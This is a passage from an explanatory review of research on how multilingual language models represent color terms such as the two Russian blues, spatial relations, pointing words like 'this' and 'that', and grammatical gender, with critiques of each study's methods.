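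4. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the products:

$$A(K, K') = \sum_{i,j} K_{ij}\,K'_{ij}$$

The score is 1 if the tables have the same pattern and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Like the adjusted Rand index, congruence can be high even when two languages differ at a single boundary. For example, suppose that in English light blue and dark blue have a similarity of 0.8 and each has a similarity of 0.4 with green, while in Russian all three pairs are at 0.4. The two blues are then no more alike in Russian than a blue and a green, but the congruence between the two similarity tables is still 0.87. The score stays high because each color is identical to itself in both tables.

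The researchers tested six open models from 2023 and 2024, with 2 to 9 billion adjustable numbers each. PaliGemma2 also accepts images. Average congruence across pairs of languages was:

| Model | Embeddings | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
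| Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Every model ended lower than it started, though Gemma-2-9B fell to 0.13 and then partly recovered.

The match with CIELAB, scored the same way, was weak. For English descriptions, it peaked at around 0.2 in the early layers and fell by about 80% by the last layer. The peak was 0.31 to 0.41 for descriptions containing a basic color term, such as *bright red*, and 0.07 to 0.10 for descriptions without one, such as *dull teal*.

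A model's hidden states can contain color information even when they match CIELAB only weakly. A simple classifier using hidden states from layer 6 of Mistral-7B told warm colors from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy. The researchers argue that layers that match CIELAB better also do better at such tasks. But only 12.5% of the 120 correlations they calculated were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

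They conclude that the models have learned how people talk about color, which is partly the same in every language, and not how colors look. In their view, the early layers hold the shared patterns and the later layers adapt to each language's tokens, grammar and naming habits.

### Why congruence might fall

Tokens and grammar alone could explain much of this. The embeddings depend only on which tokens a description contains, because no layer has processed them yet. *Light blue* and *light green* share a word, as do their Russian equivalents, *svetlo-siniy* and *svetlo-zelyony*. The two tables would look somewhat alike even in a model that had learned no connection between Russian and English, so a starting score of 0.6 or 0.7 is weak evidence of a shared concept of color.

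The low scores in the last layers are equally ambiguous. These layers prepare the next token, which will usually be Russian after a Russian description and English after an English one. That alone could make the hidden states diverge, even if the model relates the colors in the same way in both languages.

The descriptions also came from different people and were not translations of each other. Even two English speakers may describe the same color differently, one as *dull teal* and the other as *dark green*. A useful control would be the congruence between two sets of English descriptions of the same colors, but the researchers report congruence only between languages. If it also fell from about 0.7 to 0.5 between the English sets, the drop would have little to do with language.

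The comparisons with Russian rely on only 200 descriptions, and small samples seem to raise this kind of score. The score for the match between the last layer of Gemma-2-2B and CIELAB was 0.04 with up to 1,000 English descriptions and 0.09 with 122.

Even if the models' representations do differ by language, the differences may not match those between speakers of the languages. The researchers count both *siniy* and *goluboy* as basic color terms in Russian, but do not test whether the Russian and English tables differ most among the blues. They could also test whether pairs of languages with similar naming maps have high congruence, using Niedermann and colleagues' maps, which cover several of the same languages.

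### Which meanings differ most?

In *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, Wang, Qin and Liu (2026) compared 196 basic concepts across 81 languages. They gave single words to two older models, multilingual BERT and XLM-R-large, and measured the distances between the words' final hidden states within each language. They then calculated how similarly each pair of languages ranked the pairs of concepts by distance.

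The agreement was low, with an average rank correlation of about 0.09 in multilingual BERT and 0.07 in XLM-R-large. It was lowest for nature and motion (0.08 and 0.02) and highest for a mixed group the researchers call sociocultural (0.13 and 0.08), which includes color, numbers, time, tools and evaluations. The researchers report no separate result for color, so the group's higher score doesn't show that languages agree especially well about it. The vocabulary list behind the study has words for red, green, yellow, white and black, but none for blue.

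Sociocultural meanings differed more between languages spoken further apart, but geography had no consistent effect on the other three groups of meanings. In all four groups, less closely related languages differed more. However, the researchers measured relatedness by how similar the languages' basic words sound, and words that sound similar are often spelled similarly. In their example, the Dutch words for *who*, *when*, *how* and *what* were closer to the Afrikaans words than to the Basque ones. Dutch and Afrikaans spell all four words identically, so the model received the same text. Similar spelling probably explains some of the apparent agreement about meaning.

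The very low correlations may also be due more to flaws in the models than to differences between the languages. Wang and colleagues had to exclude Javanese because more than half of its words produced identical lists of numbers. If the lists for other languages are also poor, they will correlate weakly even where the languages are similar.

### Texts are not speakers

Wang and colleagues predict that people, too, will agree more across languages about sociocultural meanings than about nature and motion, but they acknowledge that this has not been tested. A model's hidden states reflect the texts it was trained on, and people do not write about everything they know. If Russian websites mostly mentioned *siniy* with ink and uniforms and *goluboy* with skies and eyes, a model could place the words far apart even though Russian speakers might see the two colors as similar.

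Researchers can isolate the effect of text more easily in models they train themselves. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) trained 40 small models with the same design, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages, including Chinese, German and Ukrainian. After aligning the models on 3,000 common English words, the study measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell between pairs of opposites, for instance whether *wedding dress* was closer to red or to white.

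In all 32 comparisons, the bilingual models differed more from the English-only models than English-only models with different random starting points differed from each other. This held when both models had seen the same amount of English, so the second language itself had changed how the models represented English words. The differences were largest in the middle layers, on average. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test whether these differences affected the models' answers, and they warn against treating the differences as properties of a language's speakers.

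Their result makes it more plausible that a model carries the Russian distinction over into English. Comparing prompts could not reveal this, so researchers would have to compare the model with one that never learned Russian. The existing models would allow a similar test, because Ukrainian also has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, and German does not. Researchers could check whether English *light blue* and *dark blue* are further apart in the model that learned Ukrainian than in the one that learned German.

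### Shared concepts or English ones?

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue that multilingual models work with concepts centered on English, rather than with concepts that belong to no particular language or separate concepts for each language.

Their main method, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to show which word the model would produce if it stopped there. As Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the English words *water*, *lake* and *sun* appeared in its middle layers before the French ones. An English equivalent appeared first for 71% of Mandarin words in Gemma-2-27B, which was trained mainly on English, and for 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages. English came first mostly for nouns and verbs.

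Schut and colleagues also added a pattern of activity for a topic, such as animals, to a model's hidden states while it wrote in a language other than English. Patterns from English sentences steered the text toward the topic better than patterns from sentences in that language.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, found evidence that language models can represent concepts independently of any particular language. They used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. While Llama 2 was translating *lemon* from French into Chinese, they replaced its hidden states for *lemon* with those for *book* from prompts in other languages. When they did this early enough in the network, the model wrote the Chinese word for *book*.

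They then averaged the states for *book* over several language pairs, and the model translated better with the average. They found the same in six other models. If each language had its own concept, the average should have been an unusable mixture.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A shared concept may lie closest to its English word because most of the training text was English, and the logit lens maps every hidden state to some word. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) summarizes a study that found both shared and language-specific parts in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, with English often dominating when languages competed. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reviews other work suggesting that models develop shared representations largely regardless of how much of each language is in their training data.

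But *goluboy*, unlike *book* and *lemon*, has no straightforward translation. Averaging can erase this kind of difference. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Meanings Meet*, when they patched nouns in the European model EuroLLM. French *avocat* means both *lawyer* and *avocado*. EuroLLM by itself sometimes translated it as *avocado*, but with states averaged over other languages it produced *attorney*, because the average kept the meaning most languages shared and lost the one peculiar to French.

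Models' internal representations reflect whether a word has a one-word translation in another language. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, studied emotion words in models trained on Korean and English. They varied the model, the layer and other choices to get 4,000 sets of distances from Korean words to English words and 4,000 from English to Korean. In 94% of the sets for Korean words and 97% of those for English words, words without a one-word translation were less similar to their nearest neighbor in the other language than words with one were to theirs. Given a Korean word with a one-word translation and one without, a classifier could tell which was which about 81% of the time.

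These models evidently do not reduce every Korean word to an English one. Word rarity might explain part of the result, since models align rare words less well across languages. The Russian words *siniy* and *goluboy* are both common, so rarity would affect a test of them less.

### What to expect for *siniy* and *goluboy*

The three possibilities lead to different predictions about the two Russian blues:

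| Concepts | Hidden states for *siniy* and *goluboy* | Effect of a Russian prompt on distances among blues |
|---|---|---|
| Centered on English | Both close to *blue*, perhaps marked as dark or light | Little or none |
| Shared by all languages | Two concepts, which *dark blue* and *light blue* also activate | Little or none |
| Separate for each language | Further apart than *dark blue* and *light blue* are in English | Light and dark blues move apart |

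If either of the first two possibilities is true, a model's similarity ratings should barely change with the prompt language. Either one would also explain why Claude gave the same color code for *blue* and its translations.

Activation patching could help to tell them apart. Researchers could copy the hidden states for *goluboy* into a prompt that translates into Greek. If the model wrote *galazio* (light blue), the hidden states would have preserved the distinction between light and dark blue. If it wrote *ble* (dark blue), the model would probably have reduced *goluboy* to plain blue. A model with English-centered concepts could also write *galazio* if it had stored *goluboy* as *light blue*, so researchers would also need the logit lens to check whether those English words appeared in the intermediate layers.

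As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study of how models represent the two Russian blues internally. The blog post *The Shape of Blue* describes an informal test in Llama 3.1. The Russian terms for light and dark blue fell into two cleanly separate groups in 26 of 32 layers (81%), while the English terms did so in 40% of layers. However, *svetlo-siniy*, literally "light *siniy*", grouped with the dark blues, so the groups may reflect the terms' shared root instead of their color.

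A proper test would keep color words out of the prompt, for example by putting the same hex codes into Russian and English questions and comparing the hidden states for the codes. If the states for light and dark blues were further apart in Russian, researchers could shift one toward the other and check whether the model then rated the two colors as more alike.

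## Does the pattern hold for space, pointing words and grammatical gender?

Languages differ in how they divide spatial relations, distances and household objects, as well as colors. Models use each language's own spatial words, but often fail to match how its speakers use them where that usage differs from English. Many languages assign a gender to every noun, and models have learned which articles and adjectives go with which nouns. Nobody has shown that a noun's gender changes how a model judges the object it names.

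### In, on and *en*

English speakers say that a cup is *on* a table and a fish is *in* a bowl. The Spanish word *en* covers both, though Spanish also has more specific words such as *sobre* (on) and *adentro* (inside). Korean speakers often use verbs, such as *kkiwojyeo* (fitted on) for a ring on a finger and *geollyeo* (hanging) for a phone on a wall. Linguists compare these systems using a standard set of 71 drawings, the Topological Relations Picture Series, which serves roughly the same purpose for space as the Munsell chips do for color.

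In *Quantifying and extending the coverage of spatial categorization data sets*, Li, Carstensen and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to label each drawing with one spatial term in each of 23 languages. For seven of the languages, they also had labels from at least 13 speakers.

Each of the model's labels got two scores. The binary score is 1 if at least one speaker gave the same label and 0 otherwise. The graded score is the share of speakers who gave it. Suppose 12 of 20 Spanish speakers say *sobre* for a drawing and the other eight say *en*. A model that answers *en* gets a binary score of 1 but a graded score of 0.4. The highest possible graded score for this drawing is 0.6, because the speakers disagree.

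Gemini's binary score averaged 0.91 across the seven languages, so for about 65 of the 71 drawings it gave a label that some speaker had used. Its graded score averaged 0.48. In English, Chinese, French and Japanese, the graded score was within 0.15 of the highest possible, but it fell further below the maximum in Dutch and Spanish.

In Spanish, Gemini answered *en* for 41 of the 71 drawings. Spanish speakers often used more specific terms, such as *sobre* for the cup on the table and *adentro* for the fish in the bowl. In Korean, which had the lowest binary score, Gemini gave the general location marker *-e* for 15 drawings, although the speakers never used that marker alone. The prompt asked for a single spatial term, which may have made verbs less likely.

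The prompt also contained an English label for every drawing. Li and colleagues instructed Gemini not to translate these labels, but a translator would write *en* for both *in* and *on*. They did not report how well a plain translation of the labels would score, so it is hard to tell how much Gemini added. Even the English result is not independent of the speakers' answers, because the prompt for English instead listed Chinese labels that Gemini had produced after being shown the English speakers' most common answers.

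The drawings had almost no effect on the scores. When Li and colleagues removed them and left only the names of the two objects and the labels, the average scores were 0.90 and 0.49. Gemini probably relied on how people usually write about cups and tables.

There is some evidence that Gemini's groupings vary across languages in the way speakers' groupings do. For 16 other languages, each represented by a single speaker, Li and colleagues measured how far the language's grouping of the drawings was from that of the nearest better-studied language. Distances based on Gemini's labels had a correlation of 0.49 with distances based on the speakers' labels. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few languages (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.83), but there would be no such correlation if Gemini used the same grouping for every language.

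### In front of and behind

Words such as *front* and *behind* depend on a point of view, and languages have different conventions for choosing one. Suppose a ball lies on the floor in front of a viewer. English speakers treat the side facing them as the ball's front. Hausa speakers in West Africa prefer to treat the far side as the front, so they describe an object beyond the ball as "in front of" it, where English speakers would say "behind". Tamil speakers usually agree with English speakers about front and back but swap left and right, as if the ball were a person facing them.

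The researchers behind *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o about such scenes in 109 languages. They showed it images of one object at different positions around another and asked whether it was in front, behind, to the left or to the right. If θ is the angle between the object's position and the exact direction named, the ideal probability of a "yes" is

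$$\frac{\cos\theta + 1}{2}$$

This is 1 if the object is exactly in that direction, 0.5 if it is off to the side and 0 if it is directly opposite. The researchers then measured how far GPT-4o's rescaled probabilities were from the ideal ones under each convention. Lower numbers mean a better fit:

| Prompt language | Error under English convention | Error under Tamil convention | Error under Hausa convention |
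|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.8 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Tamil | 40.4 | 55.2 | 51.1 |
| Hausa | 41.0 | 56.1 | 53.0 |

The English convention fit GPT-4o's answers best in all three languages. Compared with English, the model's errors in Tamil and Hausa moved in the right direction, but by no more than about two points. Hausa also allows the English reading, though its speakers favor it less, so GPT-4o's answers in Hausa would seem more confusing than impossible to them.

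The researchers suspect that English dominates because developers often train multilingual vision-language models on machine-translated captions. A caption translated into Hausa, for example, keeps the English point of view. But even in English, GPT-4o's accuracy was near chance when the prompt told it to adopt the viewpoint of another person in the scene or to use an object's own front as the reference. It may therefore lack the flexibility to use more than one convention, whatever the language of the question.

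People's conventions can shift too. The researchers cite work by Jürgen Bohnemeyer and colleagues (2014) with speakers of Indigenous languages. Those who knew Spanish better used the Spanish convention, which is the same as the English one, more often in their own language.

### This and that

English *this* and *that*, like Chinese *zhè* and *nà*, distinguish what is near the speaker from what is farther away. To understand them, a listener must know who is speaking and where they are. Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026), in *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, tested this with written scenes. In one, Ava and Irie stand at opposite ends of a long table with three plates of fruit, one near each of them and one in the middle. The reader plays Ava. One of the two says "Eat this plate of fruit" or "Eat that plate of fruit", someone does, and the reader must say which plates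 still have fruit. The options are the plate near Ava, the one near Irie, the one in the middle and "all of the above", and the reader may choose more than one.

If Ava says "this plate", the plate near her should be gone. If Irie says it, the plate near Irie should be gone. The researchers wrote five scenes with four versions each and gave them to 40 English speakers and 40 Chinese speakers. They also asked five models the same questions ten times. The table gives the percentage of answers that fit the speaker's position, counting answers that leave out the middle plate:

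| | Reader says *this* | Reader says *that* | Other person says *this* | Other person says *that* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | | | | |
| People | 76.5 | 81.5 | 62.5 | 64 |
| GPT-5.1 | 80 | 54 | 70 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 58 | 40 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 38 | 62 | 36 |
| **Chinese** | | | | |
| People | 85 | 52.5 | 86 | 53.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 80 | 38 | 72 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 | 62 | 40 | 44 |
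| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 | 20 | 0 | 12 |

English speakers handled *this* and *that* about equally well, but were less consistent when the other person spoke, with about a third of their answers still fitting their own position. Chinese speakers switched viewpoints easily, but were split almost evenly on what *nà* referred to. Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to cultural communication habits, such as a greater tolerance for ambiguity in Chinese. Their experiment does not test this, and they recruited the two groups through different online services.

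The models differed most obviously from people in how often they chose "all of the above", which means that nobody ate anything. People chose it at most 1% of the time. Averaged over the four versions, the models chose it between 31% of the time (GPT-5.1 in Chinese) and 80% (Qwen3 Max in English). Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek V3.1 did so poorly that little can be learned from their other answers. Wang and colleagues interpret "all of the above" as a safe guess carried over from ordinary multiple-choice tests. If they are right, the models misunderstood the task more than the words *this* and *that*.

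They also conclude that the models behave the same way in both languages and reason in an English-centered way, but this fits only Gemini fairly well. Its scores were similar in both languages and lower whenever the other person spoke. GPT-5.1 did much worse with *that* than with *this* in both languages, a pattern found in Chinese speakers but not English speakers. Claude's answers changed sharply with the language. When the other person said *zhè*, none of its answers fitted that person's position, and 60% said only the plate near that person remained, as if the reader had spoken. Chinese speakers almost always took the other person's viewpoint here. As with ERNIE's grouping of objects, the language of the prompt moved the answers away from those of its speakers.

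GPT-5.1 came closest to the human contrast in viewpoints. In English it averaged 67% when the reader spoke and 53% when the other person did. In Chinese it averaged 59% and 62%. But each cell in the table is based on only 50 answers about five scenes, so a difference this size could be due to chance.

Claude chose the expected pair of plates in 80% of its English answers when the reader said "that plate of yours", compared with 34% for "that plate" alone. With the pronoun, the listener knows whose plate it is and doesn't have to work out a position from *that*. If the pronoun and the pointing word conflicted, as in "this plate of yours", both people and models tended to follow the pronoun.

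Written descriptions may make such questions unusually hard. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) finds that words that depend on viewpoint are harder to use than ordinary vocabulary, and that models struggle with them even more than people do. Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, described household scenes to thirteen models in eight languages. In every language, the models scored less than half as well on questions about viewpoint as on questions about simple facts about objects. In a pilot with the same written descriptions, native speakers got none of the viewpoint questions right. A model may therefore fail viewpoint questions in Chinese even if it has learned Chinese.

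### Does a noun's gender affect how people describe the object?

*Bridge* is feminine in German (*die Brücke*) and masculine in Spanish (*el puente*). The psychologist Lera Boroditsky and colleagues reported in the early 2000s that German speakers described bridges with adjectives such as *elegant*, while Spanish speakers used adjectives such as *strong*. They took this as evidence that a noun's gender influences how people think of the object.

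The finding is in doubt. Mickan, Schiefke and Stefanowitsch (2014), in *Key is a llave is a Schlüssel*, failed to reproduce it in two tasks and suggested that the original result came from an undocumented detail of the procedure or from chance. Other experiments have found effects, and *Between Two Grammatical Gender Systems* lists some of them. *Across-language masculinity of oceans and femininity of guitars* cites a review of 43 pieces of research that called the influence of grammatical gender on concepts "strongly task- and context-dependent."

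Answering the same question for a model requires separating three things that gender could affect. The first is agreement. A German article has to match its noun's gender, so a model must track gender to write correct German. The second is co-occurrence, meaning that masculine and feminine nouns appear with different words, for whatever reason. The third is concepts. A model might judge the same object differently because its noun has a different gender, and only this would resemble a Whorfian effect.

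Models have learned grammatical gender agreement well. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) repeats an experiment in which people chose a Spanish article for an English noun, as bilinguals do when they mix the two languages. For objects whose Spanish name is feminine, people chose the feminine article 62% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 80%. For objects whose Spanish name is masculine, people chose the masculine article 89% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 96%. GPT-4o-mini followed the gender of the Spanish translation more strictly than people did, but it could choose the article that goes with *frontera* ("border") without regarding a border as feminine.

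Nouns of different genders also tend to appear with different words, but this pattern is harder to interpret. Williams, Cotterell and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns*, studied Wikipedia text in six languages. They reduced every word to its dictionary form to remove the endings that agreement adds. In all six languages, the gender of nouns for inanimate things was still related to the adjectives and verbs used with them.

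Such a link can arise even if gender has no effect on adjective choice. Suppose 80% of masculine nouns and 20% of feminine nouns name tools, and the rest name fabrics. Suppose also that *sturdy* makes up 50% of the adjectives for tools and 10% of those for fabrics, regardless of gender. Masculine nouns then get *sturdy* 42% of the time (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%) and feminine nouns 18%, only because more of the masculine nouns name tools.

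Stańczak, Du and colleagues (2023), in *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics*, therefore estimated how people would choose adjectives if nouns of each gender had the same mix of meanings:

$$p(a \mid do(g)) = \sum_n p(a \mid g, n)\,p(n)$$

Here *a* is an adjective, *g* a gender and *n* a noun's meaning. In the example, with equal numbers of tools and fabrics, *sturdy* would come out at 30% for both genders. The researchers measured the link by how much knowing the gender reduces uncertainty about the adjective. In five languages, this reduction was between 0.24 and 0.55 before the correction and below 0.001 after it.

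The near-zero result is evidence against a large effect of gender on adjectives in text. But a noun normally has only one gender in a language, so nobody can observe how Germans would describe bridges if *Brücke* were masculine. The calculation estimates this from other nouns, so the result depends on how accurate that estimate is.

### Adjectives and images from models

In *What an Elegant Bridge*, Mihaylov and Shtedritski (2024) had two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B, describe common nouns with adjectives in ten languages. They translated the adjectives into English, which removes gendered endings, and trained a classifier to guess each noun's gender from the translations.

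The classifier did better than chance, though not by much. Accuracy here is the average of the scores for masculine and feminine nouns, so always guessing one gender would score 50%. Using Mistral's adjectives, the classifier scored between 54% (Hindi) and 70% (Greek), with an average of 62%. When trained on nine languages and tested on the tenth, it averaged 58%, ranging from 49% for Hindi to 63% for Portuguese.

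Mihaylov and Shtedritski conclude that the models are biased in similar ways in different languages, but the nouns' meanings, which their experiment did not control for, could produce the same result. Words with a common origin often have the same gender in related languages, so a classifier that has learned what French feminine nouns tend to mean will have some success predicting gender in Italian. Some of the nouns probably also refer to people, since *brave* and *dedicated* were among the adjectives linked to masculine nouns.

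Nouns whose gender differs between two languages would be more informative. *Bridge* is feminine in German and masculine in Spanish, while *key* is masculine in German (*Schlüssel*) and feminine in Spanish (*llave*). Researchers could show a vision-language model pictures of both and ask in each language how delicate they look, without naming either object. If grammatical gender affected the ratings, the model would rate the bridge as more delicate in German and the key as more delicate in Spanish. A general tendency to give higher ratings in one language could not produce both differences.

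Image generators respond strongly to grammatical gender, but the evidence comes from pictures of people. *Beyond Content* (Saeed, Raza and colleagues, 2025) prompted them for pictures of a person using 200 nouns whose gender conflicts with a stereotype, such as the feminine French *sentinelle* (guard). With masculine nouns, 73% of the people in the pictures looked male, compared with 22% for the English translations. With feminine nouns, 38% looked female, compared with 28% in English.

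The effect of feminine nouns varied widely. The share of female figures in images from the generator Flux rose from 15% with English prompts to 53% with French ones. For OpenAI's DALL-E 3, the share fell from 53% with English prompts to 25% with German ones.

These results do not show that grammatical gender changes a generator's concept of a guard. In a sentence about a person, masculine or feminine grammar often indicates that person's sex, and a generator trained on captions would learn to use it. The prompts also contained articles and adjectives that agreed with the noun, such as *un seul* or *une seule* ("a single"), so the pictures may reflect those words as much as the noun.

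Researchers who look for gender inside a model face the same difficulty. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (Xiao and Li, 2026) identified a direction in the hidden states of Spanish and French models that separates masculine from feminine nouns. The separation was cleanest in short, neutral sentences. A model needs this information to make words agree in gender, so finding it doesn't by itself show whether the model treats bridges as feminine.

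### Household objects

Languages also group bottles, jars and boxes differently. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) used the names that 32 Dutch speakers, 30 French speakers and 30 bilinguals gave to pictures of 192 household containers. According to the paper, speakers of different languages perceive similarities among containers in nearly the same way. So a model that named the containers differently in Dutch and French but rated their similarity alike would behave much as people do.

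As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a comparison between models and speakers. The container data would suit one well because the bilinguals named every picture in both languages, so researchers could compare a multilingual model with people who also know both. *Everybody Likes to Sleep* (2025) covers a wider range of languages, with object names from speakers of 30.

### Is the amount of text the reason?

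Models match speakers most closely on distinctions that are explicit in text. German nouns appear with gendered articles in millions of sentences, and a pronoun such as *yours* indicates the owner. But a sentence describing a dog as "in front of the tree" rarely shows where the writer was standing, so a model could train on a great deal of Hausa text without learning which side of the tree its speakers mean.

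Models depart from speakers in different ways. Gemini defaulted to a general word when labeling spatial relations in Spanish and Korean, while GPT-4o applied the English convention for front and back. The models that read about plates of fruit often chose an answer that avoided the distinction. A preference for general words cannot explain the color results either, because GPT-4 used more color names than people did.

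A model probably needs a minimum amount of text in a language to do well on these tasks. GPT-4o's answers about space were nearly random in Konkani, Kurdish and Amharic, which are scarce in training data. The evidence that more text helps beyond that minimum is weak. Gemini's Spanish labels were further from the best possible score than its Japanese ones, although Spanish has far more text than most languages. Claude misread *zhè*, although Chinese is also among the languages with the most text.

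Saeed and colleagues report that grammatical gender affected images more in Spanish, French and German than in Italian and Russian, for which they assume models have less training data. Their results show this difference for two of the three image generators, but in the third, Flux, masculine nouns raised the share of men by about 68 percentage points in both groups of languages.

None of these studies measured how much text the models had seen. Comparing Tamil, Hausa and English cannot separate the effect of the amount of text from that of the convention, because the two languages with less text are also the two whose speakers depart from the English convention. To separate them, researchers would need to test a language with plenty of text and a different convention, or one with little text and the English convention. If GPT-4o did well in the language with little text and poorly in the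 one with plenty, the amount of text would not be the main reason for the difference.

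## Are the categories copied from text or produced by a learning bias?

GPT-4 almost certainly learned from Russian text to use *siniy* and *goluboy* for different blues. Why models group colors in human-like ways at all is less clear. They may repeat associations between colors and names from their training text, or they may, as people seem to, favor vocabularies that are simple for their level of accuracy. The best evidence for such a learning bias comes from an experiment in which Google's Gemini 2.0 learned invented color words and passed them on. Its groupings became more human-like over time, but Gemini had already learned a great deal about real color words, which could have produced the same result.

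### What copying would predict

The codes that set a web page's colors sit close to the text people read. According to *Large Language Models estimate fine-grained human color-concept associations* (2024), this lets a model learn from text which colors go with which words. Some pages also have tables that pair hex codes with names. A model that relied on memorized tables should make characteristic errors.

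A model that learned color names from tables should overuse rare names, because a table lists *red* and *burgundy* once each, whereas people say *red* far more often. GPT-4 does overuse rare names, which fits this prediction. A model that learned from ordinary text should underuse them, because common names dominate such text. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, trained small networks on names that English speakers had used in a color-guessing game. The most common name appeared 2,585 times, compared with an average of 328, and the networks learned the rare names only weakly. When the researchers duplicated the examples of rare names, the networks used a larger vocabulary.

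A model that copies tables should also do worse in small languages or fall back on translated English names, because those languages probably have few such tables. Claude's colors for Himba words fit this prediction too, but a general shortage of Himba text would explain them equally well.

Slightly altered codes are a more direct test. There are about 16.8 million hex codes, and tables of color names cover only a tiny fraction of them. A model that could only recall exact entries would name #0000FF correctly but fail on #0103FC, which looks almost the same. A model that matched each code to the nearest entry in a memorized table would still name both correctly. That matching is harder when the notation changes, and GPT-4's naming did get worse with CIELAB coordinates.

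*Representation in large language models* (2025) describes an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) that is strong evidence against pure recall. They gave a GPT model 60 examples of RGB codes with their names, then asked it to name colors from another part of the spectrum. In a second version, they reassigned the names systematically, so that each code had the wrong name but the relations between the colors stayed the same. Memorized pairs of codes and names would not help the model in this version. The correct name was among its top three answers only 36% of the time, but this rate was the same in both versions, so the model had evidently learned how colors relate to each other.

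Nobody appears to have measured directly how much of a model's color naming depends on memorized tables.

### Simple but accurate vocabularies

The alternative explanation builds on a theory of human languages called the Information Bottleneck. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) proposes that languages balance keeping the vocabulary simple, which favors few words, with letting a listener work out which color the speaker means, which favors many.

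In their model, a speaker sees a color and forms a slightly uncertain impression of it, *M*. The speaker then chooses a word, *W*, and the listener uses it to infer the color, *U*. Complexity is the amount of information about the impression that the word carries, in bits:

$$I(M;W) = \sum_{m,w} p(m)\,q(w|m)\log_2\frac{q(w|m)}{q(w)}$$

Here *p(m)* is how often speakers need to communicate an impression, *q(w|m)* is how likely they are to use the word *w* for it, and *q(w)* is how often they use *w* overall. Accuracy, *I(W;U)*, is the amount of information the word gives the listener about the color. The best vocabulary minimizes

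$$I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;U)$$

where β sets how many bits of complexity one bit of accuracy is worth.

As an example, take four equally common colors: light green, dark green, light blue and dark blue. Speakers always perceive the hue correctly but are only 80% sure of the shade. Four vocabularies then compare as follows, with the lowest total being the best:

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | Total at β = 2 | Total at β = 5 |
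|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Green* and *blue* | 1 | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| *Light* and *dark* | 1 | 0.28 | 0.44 | −0.39 |
| A word for each color | 2 | 1.28 | −0.56 | −4.39 |

The words *green* and *blue* each narrow four colors to two, so using them takes one bit of complexity. Using four words adds a second bit of complexity but only 0.28 bits of accuracy, because speakers are unsure of the shade. The extra words are worthwhile only if β is above about 3.6. *Light* and *dark* are as complex as *green* and *blue* but much less accurate, so accuracy depends on how a language groups colors as well as how many words it has.

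Accuracy can never exceed complexity, because a word cannot give the listener more information about the color than it carries about the speaker's impression of it. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018) notes that one word for all colors is therefore enough if β is 1 or less.

Zaslavsky and colleagues found that the best-fitting β for real languages was only slightly above 1, averaging 1.03. They compared English and the languages of the World Color Survey with artificial versions made by rotating each language's categories around the hue circle. In 93% of cases, the real language achieved a better balance than all 39 of its rotated versions. The theory fits the smallest vocabularies less well, because it predicts an early word for yellow, whereas languages with few color words mainly have categories for black, white and red.

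A vocabulary can also be efficient without resembling a human one. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2023) generated 800 artificial vocabularies by choosing random colors as the centers of categories. These tended to be more efficient than the vocabularies of real languages, but 38% were clearly unlike any language in the survey. To show that a model has a human-like bias, researchers therefore need to test whether its vocabulary resembles those of human languages as well as whether it is efficient.

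### English naming in 39 models

Imel and Zaslavsky tested language models in both ways. They reported the first results in *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias* (2025) and presented an expanded version at the ICLR conference in 2026. In the later version, the 39 models named each chip from a list of 14 terms, such as *blue*, *peach* and *maroon*.

Only the larger, recent models with instruction tuning (extra training in following requests) came close to English speakers' color categories. Many models without this training produced no coherent categories. In the 2025 version, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.69 for similarity to English speakers with images of the colors and 0.65 with RGB values. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.55 with RGB values and used a simpler set of categories than English speakers do.

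The researchers also tested Olmo 2 32B at different points in its training. Its naming improved only slightly toward the end of the main phase, which used up to 6 trillion tokens. It then improved sharply within the first 1,000 steps of a second phase, whose data included academic text and examples of instructions. This rapid gain suggests that Olmo had already learned much about color names and was now learning to answer the question. Telling the model that the numbers were RGB values could also improve its answers, which supports the same explanation. A model may therefore have learned more about color names than a poor score shows.

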